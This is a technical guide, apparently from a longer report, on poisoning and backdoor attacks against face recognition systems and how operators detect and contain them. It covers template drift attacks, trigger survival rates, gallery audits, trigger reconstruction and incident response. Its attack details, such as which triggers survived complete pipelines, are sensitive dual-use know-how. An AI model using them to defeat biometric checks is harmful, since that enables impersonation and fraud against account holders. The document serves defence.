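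Suppose again that the threshold is 45 degrees, the victim's template is at 0 degrees and the attacker's face is at 80. Each update moves the template halfway towards the latest accepted image. The attacker first submits an altered image at 40 degrees, which is accepted and moves the template to 20. An image at 60 degrees is now within the threshold and moves the template to 40. The attacker's unaltered face is now 40 degrees away and matches. The victim's face is also 40 degrees away, so the victim still gets in and has no reason to report a problem.

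*Biometric Backdoors* (2019) tested poisoning attacks on several recognition models and matching methods, assuming the attacker had limited knowledge of the system. Against some matching methods, attacks using a single poisoned image succeeded more than 40% of the time.

The paper's countermeasure measures the angles between successive changes to a template and flags a run of changes in similar directions. Ordinary changes in light, hair and expression move the template in varying directions, but an attacker has to keep pushing it towards the same face. For a single image, the detector's equal error rate was around 7%, meaning that at one setting it missed about 7% of poisoned images and wrongly rejected about 7% of legitimate updates. After two poisoned images, it detected over 99% of attacks. This is roughly what we would expect if the misses were independent, since the chance of missing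 both images would be 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.5%.

A detector that rejects a legitimate update does little harm, because the customer has already been let in and the old template stays in place. An operator can therefore tolerate a 7% error rate for updates, though the same rate would be unacceptable when deciding whether to let someone in.

A fixed limit adds further protection. If the system learns only from images within 30 degrees of the original enrolment template, repeated updates can never move the template more than 30 degrees from it. In the illustration, the attacker would still be at least 50 degrees away and would not match. More generally, the attack fails if

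update limit + match threshold < angle between the victim's original template and the attacker's face

The price is that the template adapts less to real changes, so some customers will have to enrol again after a few years.

### Auditing the gallery

The audit begins by recomputing every template from its stored enrolment photo, using the same model version that produced the original. The two versions should be almost identical, so an overwritten template will stand out. This works only if the attacker could not replace the photo too. Operators should keep the photos on a separate system with different administrators, and record a cryptographic hash of each photo at enrolment, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered.

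In a system that updates templates, the recomputed and stored versions will differ for legitimate reasons. Checking whether they still match is too weak a test, because an attacker can move a template without crossing the match threshold. In the illustration, the attacker moved it by 40 degrees, and the threshold was 45. A better test is to rank all records by how far the stored template differs from the recomputed one and inspect those with the largest differences.

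The auditor then compares every template with every other one. A gallery of 10,000 people contains 49,995,000 pairs. At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in a million, about 50 of these pairs would match by chance. Each pair involves two templates, so about one template in a hundred would have a false match. A template that matches three or four people is therefore highly suspicious, although relatives and blurred photos also produce clusters. The comparison will find a morph if both contributors have records of their own. It will usually miss a template made with a trigger, because the other people in the gallery were not wearing the trigger when they enrolled.

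To find such a template, the auditor has to compare the images from sessions accepted under each name. A recognition model from another supplier, trained on other images, should show when several people have been using one identity. The model in service can't show this if it is backdoored, because it gives everyone wearing the trigger the same embedding. The comparison also requires the operator to have kept some session images, which privacy rules may allow only for a short period.

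The last records to check are the update histories. For each change to a template, the log should show the time, the device, the image that caused the change, and the account of any administrator involved. Several updates in quick succession from a device new to that customer deserve a closer look, as does any template that changed without a corresponding session.

| Audit step | What it can find | What it misses |
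|---|---|---|
| Recompute each template from its enrolment photo | Overwritten templates | Fraudulent photos, including morphs |
| Compare the photo with a new supervised one | Morphs and substituted photos | Records of people who do not come back |
| Compare all templates with one another | One face under several names; morphs whose contributors have both enrolled | Most templates made with a trigger |
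| Compare the sessions under each name, using an independent model | Several people using one identity | Patterns that fool both models |
| Review the size and direction of updates | Templates that an attacker has shifted step by step | Systems that keep no history |

### What ordinary accuracy tests show about a backdoor

Testing a model on clean photos is a poor way to find out whether it contains a backdoor. In experiments by Le Roux and colleagues, a small recognition model called MobileFaceNet was 99.6% accurate on a standard set of celebrity photos. A version with a backdoor was 99.5% accurate, and its attack success rate was 100% on all seven test sets.

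Stricter tests did not separate the backdoored models from the clean ones either. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000 on a harder set of images, the backdoored MobileFaceNet wrongly rejected 20.1% of genuine pairs, against 15.3% for the clean version. For GhostFaceNetV2, the backdoored version did better, at 26.3% against 30.7%. A buyer with only one version of a model could not tell from such figures whether it was backdoored.

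The spoof detectors gave similar results. Four backdoors each reached an attack success rate of 100% when the researchers tested the detector alone. Clean detectors averaged 92.8% accuracy on ordinary images. Three of the backdoors left accuracy at 94% or higher, but the fourth reduced it to about 80%, a drop that an acceptance test should catch.

Accuracy tests also exposed a faulty version of GhostFaceNetV2, which had been poisoned in the attempt to do without an accomplice. It looked normal on the seven smaller test sets, but on the harder image set it was close to guessing which pairs matched. In the complete system, it matched about 99% of pairs of different people with no trigger present. Le Roux and colleagues suspect that grey padding from the alignment step activated the backdoor. Buyers should therefore test a model in their own system and on difficult images, although this will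 not reveal a well-made backdoor.

### Whether a trigger survives the whole system

An attack success rate measured on one model can greatly overstate the threat to a complete system, because the trigger must also get past the other components. Le Roux and colleagues combined two face detectors, two spoof detectors and five recognition models into 20 systems, and tested 15 attack cases, each with one backdoored component. The test images came from 256 people and formed more than 250,000 image pairs showing different people.

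Their survival rate multiplies three shares: the triggered faces that the face detector finds, those that the spoof detector then passes, and those that the recognition model then wrongly matches with another person carrying the trigger. In the most successful attack on their example system, the backdoor was in the face detector. Stripes across a face made it report the eyes, nose and mouth in rotated positions. The alignment step then tilted the crop, and the unmodified recognition model gave these badly aligned faces similar embeddings. The result was

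0.974 × 0.976 × 0.983 = 0.934

or 93.4%. Most other attacks on the same system did much worse.

| Backdoored component and trigger | Face found | Passed by spoof detector | Matched with another person | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face detector, stripes that shift the landmarks | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Spoof detector, patterned glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Face detector, printed pattern reported as a face | 99.9% | 32.9% | 98.8% | 32.5% |
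| Recognition model, small patch with false labels | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Spoof detector, small patch of random noise | 99.3% | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Spoof detector, patch optimised for the model | 99.1% | 7.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |

The last three attacks in the table all had an attack success rate of 100% when tested on the backdoored model by itself. The patch aimed at the recognition model still worked when it reached that model, but the spoof detector stopped about four in five of the faces wearing it. This attack's survival rate was between 18% and 21% in all 20 systems. The optimised patch probably failed because alignment resized and shifted its fine pattern.

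Changing the spoof detector could also stop the most successful attack. The rotated-landmark attack survived in 82% to 94% of cases in the ten systems that used AENet, but in less than 2% in the ten that used MobileNetV2. However, MobileNetV2 did not reliably stop a second attack, in which the stripes made the face detector report a face where there was none. That attack survived in 73% to 84% of cases with MobileNetV2, slightly more often than with AENet.

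The survival rate can overstate the risk because it counts the spoof detector only once, for the attacker's visit, although the accomplice may also have to pass it at enrolment. If each had one attempt and the results were independent, the rate for the patch aimed at the recognition model would fall from about 20% to 4%, while the landmark attack would still succeed in about 91% of cases. The rates would rise again if the accomplice could retry freely.

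The second weakness makes backdoored spoof detectors look safer than they are, because the measure counts only matches between different people. An attacker who holds up a printed photo of an enrolled user needs the trigger only to get past the spoof detector, since the photo already resembles the user. For this attack, the noise patch in the table is probably closer to 43% effective than to 1.2%.

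### A misleading 96% in the results

The column of results for false rejection rates on clean live faces seems to undermine the whole study. The rate is 96.0% for the unmodified spoof detector in the example system, and the appendix gives rates between 83.6% and 96.0% for the unmodified versions of all 20 systems. A detector that rejected nearly every genuine user would be useless, and an operator would learn nothing from attacks on a system containing it.

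The column is almost certainly mislabelled. An earlier version of the paper by Le Roux and colleagues gives an average of 89.8% for the same 20 systems and calls it a false acceptance rate, which for live faces is the share the detector let through. The figures in the appendix average about 89.8% too, so they appear to be the same measurements under a new heading. A rejection rate of 96% would also be hard to reconcile with the detectors' accuracy of 92.8% when tested alone.

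On this reading, the spoof detectors passed 84% to 96% of genuine faces and rejected 4% to 16%. These results are usable, but only one of the four combinations of face detector and spoof detector would have met the 5% limit on false rejections in the Remote Identity Validation Rally. The 97.6% in the survival calculation is also less alarming, because it is the share of live people with stripes added to their faces who passed as live, which is about the same as the share without stripes. It does not mean that 97.6% of masks or printed photos got through.

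The match threshold is a larger limitation. The neighbouring column has the same labelling problem, but it most likely shows that 3.7% of clean pairs of different people matched in the example system. That is 37,000 times NIST's default false match rate of 1 in a million. A commercial system with a much stricter threshold might reject some of the triggered pairs that matched here, especially where the match depended on bad alignment. The study is good evidence that a trigger can pass through several models, but its percentages should not be used to predict success rates against a commercial product.

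### The sticky-note test

Most of these experiments added the trigger to image files, but Le Roux and colleagues also tested triggers in front of a webcam. They photographed a beige sticky note at 20 angles and used the pictures to plant a backdoor in MobileFaceNet. The backdoor's ASR on image files was 100%. They then photographed ten people with the note nine times over two days and ran the pictures through a complete system. The system matched about 70% of pairs of different people when both pictures came from the same day, and about 20% when they came from different days. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in lighting and other conditions.

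The lower figure is closer to a real attack, because an accomplice would normally enrol days or months before the attacker arrives. But a 20% chance per attempt is still serious if the system allows many attempts. Five independent attempts would give a 67% chance of at least one success.

The trigger was also fragile. It failed when a hand hid two or more sides of the note, when someone crossed out the note with a pen, and when squeezing the note caused uneven shading. The backdoor seems to have depended on clean edges and a large beige area.

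A printed pattern that the face detector reported as a face was more reliable than the rotated-landmark attack, in which the reported landmark positions flickered between right and wrong. When the accomplice and the attacker used the same pattern, the survival rate was above 95%, because the system was in effect comparing two pictures of that pattern. Both physical tests were small, and neither used a commercial product.

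### Poisoning a spoof detector without false labels

The attacks on spoof detectors described so far added a visible trigger to pictures of fakes and relabelled them as "live", at a poisoning rate of 10%. A reviewer could notice both changes. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) tested a version that is much harder to notice. They embedded the features of one chosen picture of a spoofing attack in genuine live photos, which kept their correct "live" labels and looked almost unchanged. A detector trained on these photos was meant to accept the chosen fake and still reject others.

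The attack needed many poisoned photos. On the SiW dataset, Iwamatsu and colleagues reached an attack success rate of 100% against two detectors, but only after replacing 50% of the live training images for one and 60% for the other. On OULU-NPU, they reached only 43% after replacing 80%.

The paper describes the detectors' overall accuracy as almost unaffected, which is true of some results. The average of APCER and BPCER fell slightly, from 2.56% to 1.98%, for the detector that needed 60%, but rose from 12.68% to 19.06% for the one that needed 50%. An operator who had measured the earlier version of that second detector would probably notice the increase.

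Someone who can replace half of the live images is in practice the data supplier, or controls the supplier's systems. Visual inspection would do little against such an attacker. A more useful defence is to obtain live images from several unrelated sources, so that none contributes half of them, and to compare detectors trained with and without each source. The experiments used image files and measured success only on the chosen fake, so they do not show how well the attack would work when someone holds a printed photo up to a camera.

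### Checking where a model came from

The easiest test of a model is to compare its file with the one the supplier released. The supplier publishes a signed hash of the file, and the operator computes the hash again at delivery and at every restart. If the hashes differ, someone has changed the file or it is the wrong version.

Checking a purchased model against the supplier's hash requires no training data and works for every kind of network, but it cannot detect a backdoor that was in the model before the supplier computed the hash. For that risk, the buyer needs a record of which datasets and versions the supplier used, who collected and labelled them, whether training started from somebody else's weights, and which contractors had access. If a dataset later turns out to contain poisoned images, the operator can use the record to identify which models to suspect, though the record does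 not prove that the other data were clean.

Operators who hold the training data can also check the hashes of individual images. This matters most for datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, because the image at an address may have changed since the list was compiled.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Trigger reconstruction looks for a backdoor in the model itself. The tester takes a set of clean images and has a program search for one small pattern that changes the model's answer on nearly all of them. In a common form, the program looks for a pattern p and a mask m that minimise

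average error of f((1 − m) · x + m · p) against answer t, plus λ × size of m

Here x is a clean image, f is the model and t is the answer the attacker may have wanted. The mask determines which pixels the pattern covers, and λ determines how strongly the search favours small patterns. Almost any model will give a wrong answer if the pattern covers the whole picture, so the warning sign is an unusually small pattern that has the same effect. In a backdoored model, a pattern covering 2% of the picture may be enough.

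A tester can check a spoof detector for a backdoor by taking pictures of known fakes and searching for a small pattern that makes the detector classify them as live. This method suits spoof detectors because they have only two output classes. It requires the model's weights, or at least a great many queries, but not the training images. Le Roux and colleagues recommend existing backdoor defences from classifier research for spoof detectors, and point to scanning tools designed for object detection for face detectors.

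Recognition models are harder to check for backdoors. Reconstruction methods for classifiers run the search once for every possible answer, but a deployed recognition model has no list of people because developers remove the part of the network that identified them after training. A tester could instead search for a pattern that makes many different faces produce similar embeddings, as the accomplice's backdoor does. Le Roux and colleagues report no test showing how well such a search would work, and they cite earlier research warning that no defence existed against this kind of backdoor in open-set face recognition.

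Such a search would also find weaknesses in clean models. Le Roux and colleagues tested a patterned mask on recognition models without any backdoor. When the faces reached the recognition model, it matched 90% to 99% of pairs of different people wearing the mask. Finding a pattern therefore does not prove that anyone planted it. The tester should run the same search on models known to be clean and check whether a much smaller pattern works on the suspect model. A search for small patterns may also miss a trigger that covers the whole face, such as the stripes.

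### Comparison with an independent model

Two models trained by different people on different images are unlikely to contain the same backdoor. An operator can therefore run the same pairs of photos through both and look for pairs that one model accepts and the other clearly rejects. Each model needs its own threshold, set so that both have the same false match rate (FMR).

Le Roux and colleagues discuss a defence of this kind called Model Pairing. Unnervik and colleagues had demonstrated it on recognition models with a backdoor that let one specific attacker impersonate one specific victim. Le Roux and colleagues expect Model Pairing to work against the accomplice's backdoor too, but they did not test this. They also doubt that every operator can run several networks at once and be sure that at least one is clean.

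Running the second model overnight on a sample of sessions avoids much of the cost. Suppose 50,000 customers make 1,000,000 genuine visits and the second model wrongly rejects 1% of them. That produces 10,000 disagreements, which is far too many to review but only 0.2 per customer on average. Ordinary errors are spread over many people, while those from a backdoor are concentrated under the accomplice's name, so a reviewer can begin with the few customers who have five or more disagreements. Many of these customers will just have a poor enrolment photo.

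The method requires no training data and works on a purchased model. It fails if both models started from the same poisoned weights or learned from the same poisoned dataset, so the operator should ask both suppliers about their sources. It may also fail against the patterned mask. That pattern fooled models it was not optimised for, so both models might accept two mask-wearers as the same person, leaving no disagreement to investigate.

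### Checks on incoming images

The operator can also look for triggers in the images that arrive during use. A simple way is to add a second face detector and compare the results. In the attack with the 93.4% survival rate, the average error in the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth was more than eight times its normal value. An independent detector would probably place them correctly, and the system could reject the image or ask for another when the two detectors disagree. The same comparison would expose a printed pattern that only the backdoored detector identifies as a face. Le Roux and colleagues recommend in an earlier version of their study that several detectors be used in this way to clean training data. Extending the idea to live sessions is reasonable, but there is no measured detection rate for it.

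A system can also cover different parts of the picture and repeat the comparison. A genuine match should remain when the program covers a small area at the edge of the face, while a match that disappears when it covers a sticky note is suspicious. The note's sensitivity to pen marks and hidden edges suggests that this could work for small patches, but it will be less useful for stripes across the whole face.

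General image-quality filters are a weak substitute. When Le Roux and colleagues added one to the example system in a preliminary test, it let through about 90% of faces with a small patch, 79% with a patterned mask and 70% with stripes.

| Test | Does it work without the training data? | Evidence on face models |
|---|---|---|
| File hash and signed history | Yes, but the hash reveals only changes made after signing | The hash works for any model; the history is as reliable as the supplier |
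| Accuracy on clean images | Yes | Missed nearly all the backdoors tested by Le Roux and colleagues |
| Trigger reconstruction | Yes, if the tester has access to the weights | Designed for models with fixed answers; suitable for spoof detectors, unproven for recognition models |
| Comparison with an independent model | Yes | Shown on recognition models for one attacker and one victim; untested against the accomplice's backdoor |
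| Second face detector on incoming images | Yes | Recommended for cleaning training data; no measured rate in live use |
| Inspection of the training images | No | Depends on the type of poisoning |

A buyer without the training data can therefore run most of these tests, but none of them can prove that a recognition model is clean. Early identity pruning, the only new defence that Le Roux and colleagues tried themselves, works only during training from scratch.

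### Evidence of poisoning in deployed systems

The evidence for poisoned face models comes from laboratories. Le Roux and colleagues poisoned models they had trained on public datasets, as did Iwamatsu and colleagues, and neither paper documents a victim outside the laboratory. Travellers and fraudsters, however, are known to have spoofed real systems with masks and false photos.

The frequency of poisoning is unknown, partly because a backdoored model performs normally on clean photos, and an operator who never compares it with another model would see a series of successful matches. Operators therefore have to set priorities by how easy each attack is and how much the check costs. Overwriting a template requires only write access to one database, and submitting a morph requires only a photo, while a backdoor in the recognition model requires access to the training process and usually an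 accomplice as well. Regular gallery audits should therefore get the first share of the budget, since they are cheap and can also reveal the record that an accomplice left behind.

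## Containing an attack in the first hours and days

An operator who finds signs of an attack usually has to act before knowing the cause. A customer may report that a stranger got into their account, but the stranger could have used a mask, a virtual camera, an overwritten template or a backdoor. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) defines containment as preventing an incident from expanding. Full recovery often takes weeks or months, so the first measures should limit the harm whatever the cause and be easy to reverse.

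The order below suits most cases. Different people can start the first three steps at the same time.

| Step | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save images, scores, logs, model files and dataset versions | Storage, and keeping sensitive data for longer | The system or its supplier has already deleted the images |
| 2. Find out which asset the attacker reached | A few hours of specialist time | The attacker reached several, and the search stops at one |
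| 3. Move high-risk decisions to another means of identification | Delays for customers and work for staff | The attacker also controls the customer's phone or email |
| 4. Close the route the attacker used | Genuine users of that route lose access | The attacker switches to another route |
| 5. Stop automatic template updates and the intake of training data | Slightly more false rejections as faces change | The attacker's images are already in use |
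| 6. Suspend suspect templates | Some innocent customers have to enrol again | The accomplice's record is not among the suspects |
| 7. Return to an earlier model | Usually lower accuracy, and possibly hours of computing | The earlier model has the same backdoor |
| 8. Re-examine past decisions | Many hours of review | The logs do not go back far enough |
| 9. Notify those affected | Legal work and calls from worried customers | The attacker has changed the contact details |

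Several of these steps interrupt a service that people depend on, so the operator should decide in advance who has the authority to order them. NIST also suggests considering how long each measure should last. An emergency workaround might have to be removed within hours, and a temporary one within two weeks. Without an end date, a check that someone switched off during the attack may stay off long after it is over.

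### Saving the evidence

The operator should first copy everything that the later steps will change. This includes the full camera images and aligned crops, the scores and thresholds, the gallery and its update history, the files of all three neural networks, and every available version of the training set with its labels. The images are needed because embeddings can show that the system treated several people as one, but not that they were all wearing the same object, such as a sticky note.

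When responders decide what data to keep, NIST advises them to consider the cost of the hardware and software needed to read it later. A model, for example, may give different scores without its original alignment code and software libraries, so it is safer to save a copy of the whole running system. The responders should then compute a hash of each file and store the copies where the system's usual administrators cannot alter them, in case one of them is involved in the attack.

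Session records are cheap to store. A service that makes 200,000 face checks a day, at 2 MB each, produces 5.6 TB in two weeks. Automatic deletion is a bigger problem, because many operators erase session images after a few days or weeks. The operator has to pause the deletion of relevant records within hours, and a lawyer should confirm which records it may keep.

If a vendor runs the checks, the images may exist only on its servers. Haider's *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?* recommends asking vendors how long they keep the session evidence that an investigation might need. Haider works for a company that sells identity checks, but the advice applies to that company's products too.

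Responders sometimes let an attacker continue in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can watch the attack. NIST tells them to consult the legal department first, because delaying containment gives the attacker time to reach other systems. The delay is hard to justify when the attacker can enter a building or empty a customer's account.

### Finding out what the attacker reached

An engineer can rerun a suspicious session on an isolated copy of the system and inspect the result at each stage. If the image shows a print or a mask, the spoof detector missed a presentation attack. If the face looks live but the log contains signs of a virtual camera or an emulator, an injection attack is more likely.

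The remaining case is a live stranger who used an ordinary phone and still matched the customer's template. The engineer should recompute that template from the enrolment photo, as in a gallery audit, and compare the stranger with both versions:

- If the stranger matches the stored template but not the recomputed one, someone has probably altered the template.
- If the stranger matches both, and an independent model also finds that the stranger matches the enrolment photo, the photo itself may be fraudulent. The stranger may also be a twin or a close lookalike.
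- If the stranger matches both but the independent model clearly rejects the pair, the operator should suspect a backdoor.

These tests can be wrong about a single blurred photo, so the engineer should repeat them on images from several sessions. NIST also advises looking for the same signs on other potential targets, since a superficial search can miss an attack that is still running elsewhere. An attacker who overwrote one template, for example, had write access to the gallery and may have changed others.

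| Finding | First actions | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation attack | Ask for a second means of identification in high-risk sessions, limit retries, and add a different kind of spoof detector | Retraining the recognition model |
| Injection attack | Block the affected app version or web channel, require device integrity checks, and get the supplier's session records | Asking staff to spot deepfakes by eye |
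| Tampered template | Suspend the record, revoke the login that changed it, and stop all template updates | Deleting the record before copying it |
| Suspected backdoor | Stop using the model for high-risk decisions, stop training, and switch to a trusted model if there is one | Retraining on recent logs |
| Unexplained loss of accuracy | Stop training and updates, then check recent changes to phones, apps and image processing | Lowering the match threshold to reduce complaints |

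An unexplained loss of accuracy is the hardest finding to interpret. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, gives a rule of thumb. An abrupt change is more likely to be an attack, while a slow decline is more likely to be data drift, in which the incoming data gradually diverge from the training data.

A sudden drop in accuracy can come from ordinary data drift. One of the NSA's examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would cause a sudden change. In face recognition, an app update that crops pictures differently could do the same. Attackers can also avoid causing a sudden drop by shifting a self-updating template over several months, and a backdoor may not reduce accuracy at all. A sudden drop therefore justifies pausing training while engineers investigate, but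 it does not prove that anyone attacked the system.

### Another way to identify people

The operator should first stop using face recognition for the decisions that are hardest to undo, such as large transfers, changes of phone number, new enrolments and entry to a server room. Low-risk decisions can usually continue as before, which leaves staff free to deal with the rest.

The rules for checking identity at enrolment in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) are a useful benchmark for a fallback. The approved methods include a code sent to a confirmed address or phone, a login to an existing account such as an online bank, and a comparison of faces by trained staff. NIST forbids services from using knowledge questions, such as a mother's maiden name, to verify identity, but allows them as an additional fraud check.

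Any of these methods can fail during an attack. An attacker who has persuaded the phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card will receive codes sent by text message, so NIST recommends checking whether the number has moved recently. Attackers may also try to guess a fallback password, and NIST requires services to limit the number of failed attempts on each account.

Video calls with staff are as open to injected deepfakes as automatic checks are. NIST therefore requires staff to make unpredictable requests, such as asking the caller to move an object between their face and the camera. A deepfake may flicker or lose its shape when something covers part of the face. Better software may prevent this, so the call should not be the only evidence.

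Attackers may also try to get moved to the fallback. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2024) warns that applicants with false documents may claim repeated technical problems or ask to switch to another means of communication during a live check. The operator, rather than the customer, should therefore choose the second method and use contact details that were on file before the attack began. Haider suggests a new capture on another device, a call to a number verified through another source, or a visit to a branch.

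Some genuine customers will have no suitable phone or second document. For them, NIST recommends trusted referees, who are trained staff allowed to make risk-based decisions in unusual cases. The referee must record the evidence the customer presented, the decision and the reason for any refusal. Using referees is slow. It also gives dishonest employees an opportunity to help attackers, so NIST requires controls against collusion.

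### Closing the route

How the attacker got in determines what the operator has to block. If false video entered through the website, the operator can require the phone app for a few days, but customers without a suitable phone lose access. Blocking one device affects fewer people, but an attacker with an emulator can change the device identifier.

Attackers usually tamper with a template through an administrator's login or a weak enrolment process. The operator should revoke the login and allow changes to the gallery only when two people approve them. If the attacker relied on a visible trigger at a staffed door, guards can require bare faces there, as staff do at enrolment. This adds a few seconds per visitor and does not work at an unattended door.

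NIST suggests configuring systems to perform some containment actions automatically, while keeping manual control available. For example, a face recognition system might ask for a second means of identification when one device is used under several names. Automatically suspending every customer involved would be riskier, because an attacker could trigger the rule to lock out genuine users.

### When raising the match threshold makes things worse

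Raising the match threshold requires changing only one setting and no new software. It works when the attacker scores lower than most genuine users, which is often the case with a morph or a template that the attacker has shifted only partway toward their own face. It fails when the template stores the attacker's own face, and it can fail against a good photo of the victim, which can score as high as the victim does.

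Raising the match threshold doesn't stop some backdoors, because the poisoned model gives everyone who wears the trigger nearly the same embedding, so they score higher than genuine users do. Suppose the embeddings of the accomplice and the attacker are 5 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.996, while genuine users are usually 15 to 40 degrees from their templates. If the operator tightens the limit from 45 degrees to 30, which raises the threshold from 0.71 to 0.87, the attacker still matches easily, but genuine users between 30 and 40 degrees no longer do.

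Other triggers are less consistent. The sticky note that Le Roux and colleagues tested produced matches far less often when the two photos were taken on different days, so a higher threshold might have stopped some of those matches. The operator should compare the attacker's saved scores with those of genuine users before changing anything.

A higher threshold can also be expensive. Suppose a service makes 200,000 genuine checks a day and the change raises the false non-match rate (FNMR) from 1% to 4%:

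200,000 × (0.04 − 0.01) = 6,000 more rejections a day

6,000 × 3 minutes = 18,000 minutes, or 300 staff-hours a day

That is a full eight-hour shift for about 38 people. An FNMR of 4% is also four times the maximum in NIST's guidelines, which require an FNMR of at most 1% and a false match rate (FMR) of at most 1 in 10,000 for one-to-one comparisons. Letting people try again would reduce the workload but give attackers more attempts.

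An alternative is to ask for a second means of identification only in high-risk cases. If 5% of the 200,000 daily checks are high-risk, 10,000 people a day need the second check. If 90% of them can log in through an app without help, staff handle the other 1,000, which takes 50 hours at three minutes each. This measure also works against an attacker with a near-perfect match score, provided the attacker does not also control the app login.

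### Stopping updates, and why retraining can wait

On the first day, the operator should switch off automatic template updates and scheduled training jobs, including any that a supplier runs on the operator's images. Faces change slowly, so pausing these for a few days does little harm. The pause does not undo earlier updates, so a template the attacker has already shifted will still work for them.

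Retraining immediately on recent logs can build the attack into the new model, because nobody has verified the identities in those logs. Training on accepted sessions typically labels each image with the name under which the system accepted it. If an attacker got in as a customer called Anna, the attacker's face goes into the training set under Anna's name, and the new model learns to match both faces to her. A spoof detector has a similar problem, since every fake it missed goes into the new training set labelled "live".

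Keeping only the most confident matches can make this worse. Suppose the logs contain 1,000,000 accepted sessions and 500 of them show someone wearing the trigger, a poisoning rate of 0.05%. The operator keeps the 100,000 sessions with the highest match scores, believing them to be the most reliable. If all 500 triggered sessions are among them, the poisoning rate rises tenfold, to 0.5%.

The NSA recommends regular retraining to correct drift, but it also recommends sanitising the data before every training or fine-tuning run. It advises operators to keep training images in a signed database and check the database's certificate before each run. If the check fails, the operator should abort the training and audit the whole database. The check cannot find images that the system accepted and signed during the attack, so a valid signature does not make recent logs safe to train on.

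### Suspending templates

The system should stop accepting matches against a suspended template but keep the record, since investigators may need it and the customer may be innocent. The customer uses the fallback until staff take a new photo in person.

The operator should first suspend templates that show more than one sign of tampering, such as a match with another customer and an update from an unknown device. Suspending every record that looks unusual would affect too many people. In the earlier audit example, about 100 of the 10,000 templates matched somebody else by chance. Suspending them all would mean about 100 appointments, or 25 staff-hours at 15 minutes each, and nearly all of those customers would have done nothing wrong.

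If a gallery search suggests that a new applicant is already enrolled under another name, NIST requires the service to review the match manually before refusing the enrolment.

### Returning to an earlier model

Restoring an earlier model helps only if it was trained before the poisoned images entered the training set and the gallery still holds templates compatible with it. Suppose the images entered in March, the operator trained new models in February, April and July, and the first complaint came in September. Replacing the July model with the April one would achieve nothing, because both were trained after the images entered. The February model would be safe from those images unless all three models started from the same poisoned weights.

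If the operator kept the February templates, the switch may take only minutes, although people who enrolled later will have no template. Without them, the system has to recompute every template from the enrolment photos, which takes about five and a half hours for a gallery of one million people at 50 photos a second. The February model also needs its own match threshold.

NIST tells responders to check backups for signs of compromise before restoring them. For a face recognition system, this includes backups of the gallery as well as the model, because restoring an old gallery can bring back a fraudulent template that staff had removed.

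The operator has to replace the component that contains the backdoor, which can affect the other components. For example, changing the face detector can shift the crops slightly and lower genuine users' match scores, so the operator should first test the new combination on saved sessions. An older spoof detector may miss newer fakes. If the operator has no trusted earlier version of the affected component, high-risk decisions should stay on the fallback.

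### Re-examining past decisions

An attacker who got into an account before the route was closed can return without using face recognition if they registered another phone, changed the email address or enrolled an accomplice during even one session. NIST treats removing such footholds as part of eradicating an incident. The review therefore has to cover what happened after each suspicious login as well as the login itself.

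The review of past sessions should begin at the earliest date on which the attack could have worked. For a backdoor, that is the day the affected model entered service. Sixty days at 200,000 checks a day makes 12 million sessions, too many to inspect individually. If 5% of them led to high-risk decisions, limiting the review to those leaves 600,000. If an independent model or a device check then flags 0.5% of these, reviewers have 3,000 cases and about 150 hours of work. They should start with money transfers and changes of contact details, because some of them may still be reversible.

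FinCEN says that US financial institutions filed a growing number of reports about suspected deepfakes starting in 2023. Criminals had altered or generated the photos on identity documents, and some had used these documents to open accounts for receiving and laundering money from other frauds. The institutions often discovered the false photos only when they re-examined the documents from the account opening. A reverse image search, for example, can find a customer's photo in an online gallery of AI-generated faces.

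Other institutions found the false documents after an account behaved suspiciously. FinCEN lists warning signs such as rapid transactions on a new account and withdrawals immediately after deposits, often by methods that are hard to reverse. It recommends multifactor authentication, which requires at least two kinds of proof, and live audio or video checks. The alert, which summarises reports from many unnamed institutions, is good evidence that reviewing old accounts uncovers false identities. It gives no fraud figures from before and after any change, so it does not show how well the recommended defences worked.

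An operator can also reduce the damage from accounts that the review misses. Haider recommends lower limits on new accounts and an extra check before the first large withdrawal or transfer. These measures inconvenience honest new customers, but they give the operator more time to discover a false identity before the money leaves.

### Who needs to know

NIST advises organisations to follow the notification laws for their sector, their locations and the places where their customers live. These rules change often, so the operator should have a current list of contacts and deadlines ready before an attack. If the suspect is an employee, the operator should also tell the human resources department.

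In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to report a personal data breach to the supervisory authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. It need not report a breach that is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected without undue delay.

Under the GDPR, a false login that exposed a customer's account counts as a personal data breach. So does an altered template, because the definition covers unlawful alteration of personal data. An attempt to log in with a mask does not normally count if the spoof detector rejected it. The organisation can give the regulator details in stages, so it should not delay notifying them until engineers have established whether the cause was a backdoor or a bad template.

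The EU's AI Act separately requires high-risk AI systems to have protection against data poisoning where appropriate. This requirement governs how companies build and maintain systems and does not change the 72-hour deadline. It takes effect on different dates for different kinds of high-risk system. The act's high-risk category for remote biometric identification excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity, so the act may impose different duties for a bank's one-to-one face login than for a police search of a photo collection.

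FinCEN asks US financial institutions that report suspected deepfake fraud to include the key term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in the suspicious activity report, both in the note to FinCEN and in the narrative. The term lets investigators find related reports from other institutions.

The operator should contact customers at an address or phone number that predates the attack, since the current one may belong to the attacker. The message should give the date of the suspicious session, say what the operator has suspended and explain how to dispute a transaction or an enrolment. NIST requires identity services to have an easy-to-find complaints process and to let suspected victims report fraud. Their reports may reveal sessions that the automatic review missed.

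The operator should also warn organisations that rely on its identity checks, because they may have opened accounts or granted access because of a false match. If the poisoned images came from an outside supplier, it should tell the supplier too, since other customers may have trained models on the same images.

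## Finding and removing poisoned training images

Retraining on the poisoned images can plant the backdoor again, so the operator has to find them first, starting with the dataset versions saved during containment. Some checks need no model training and may narrow millions of images to a few thousand.

### Checks that need no training

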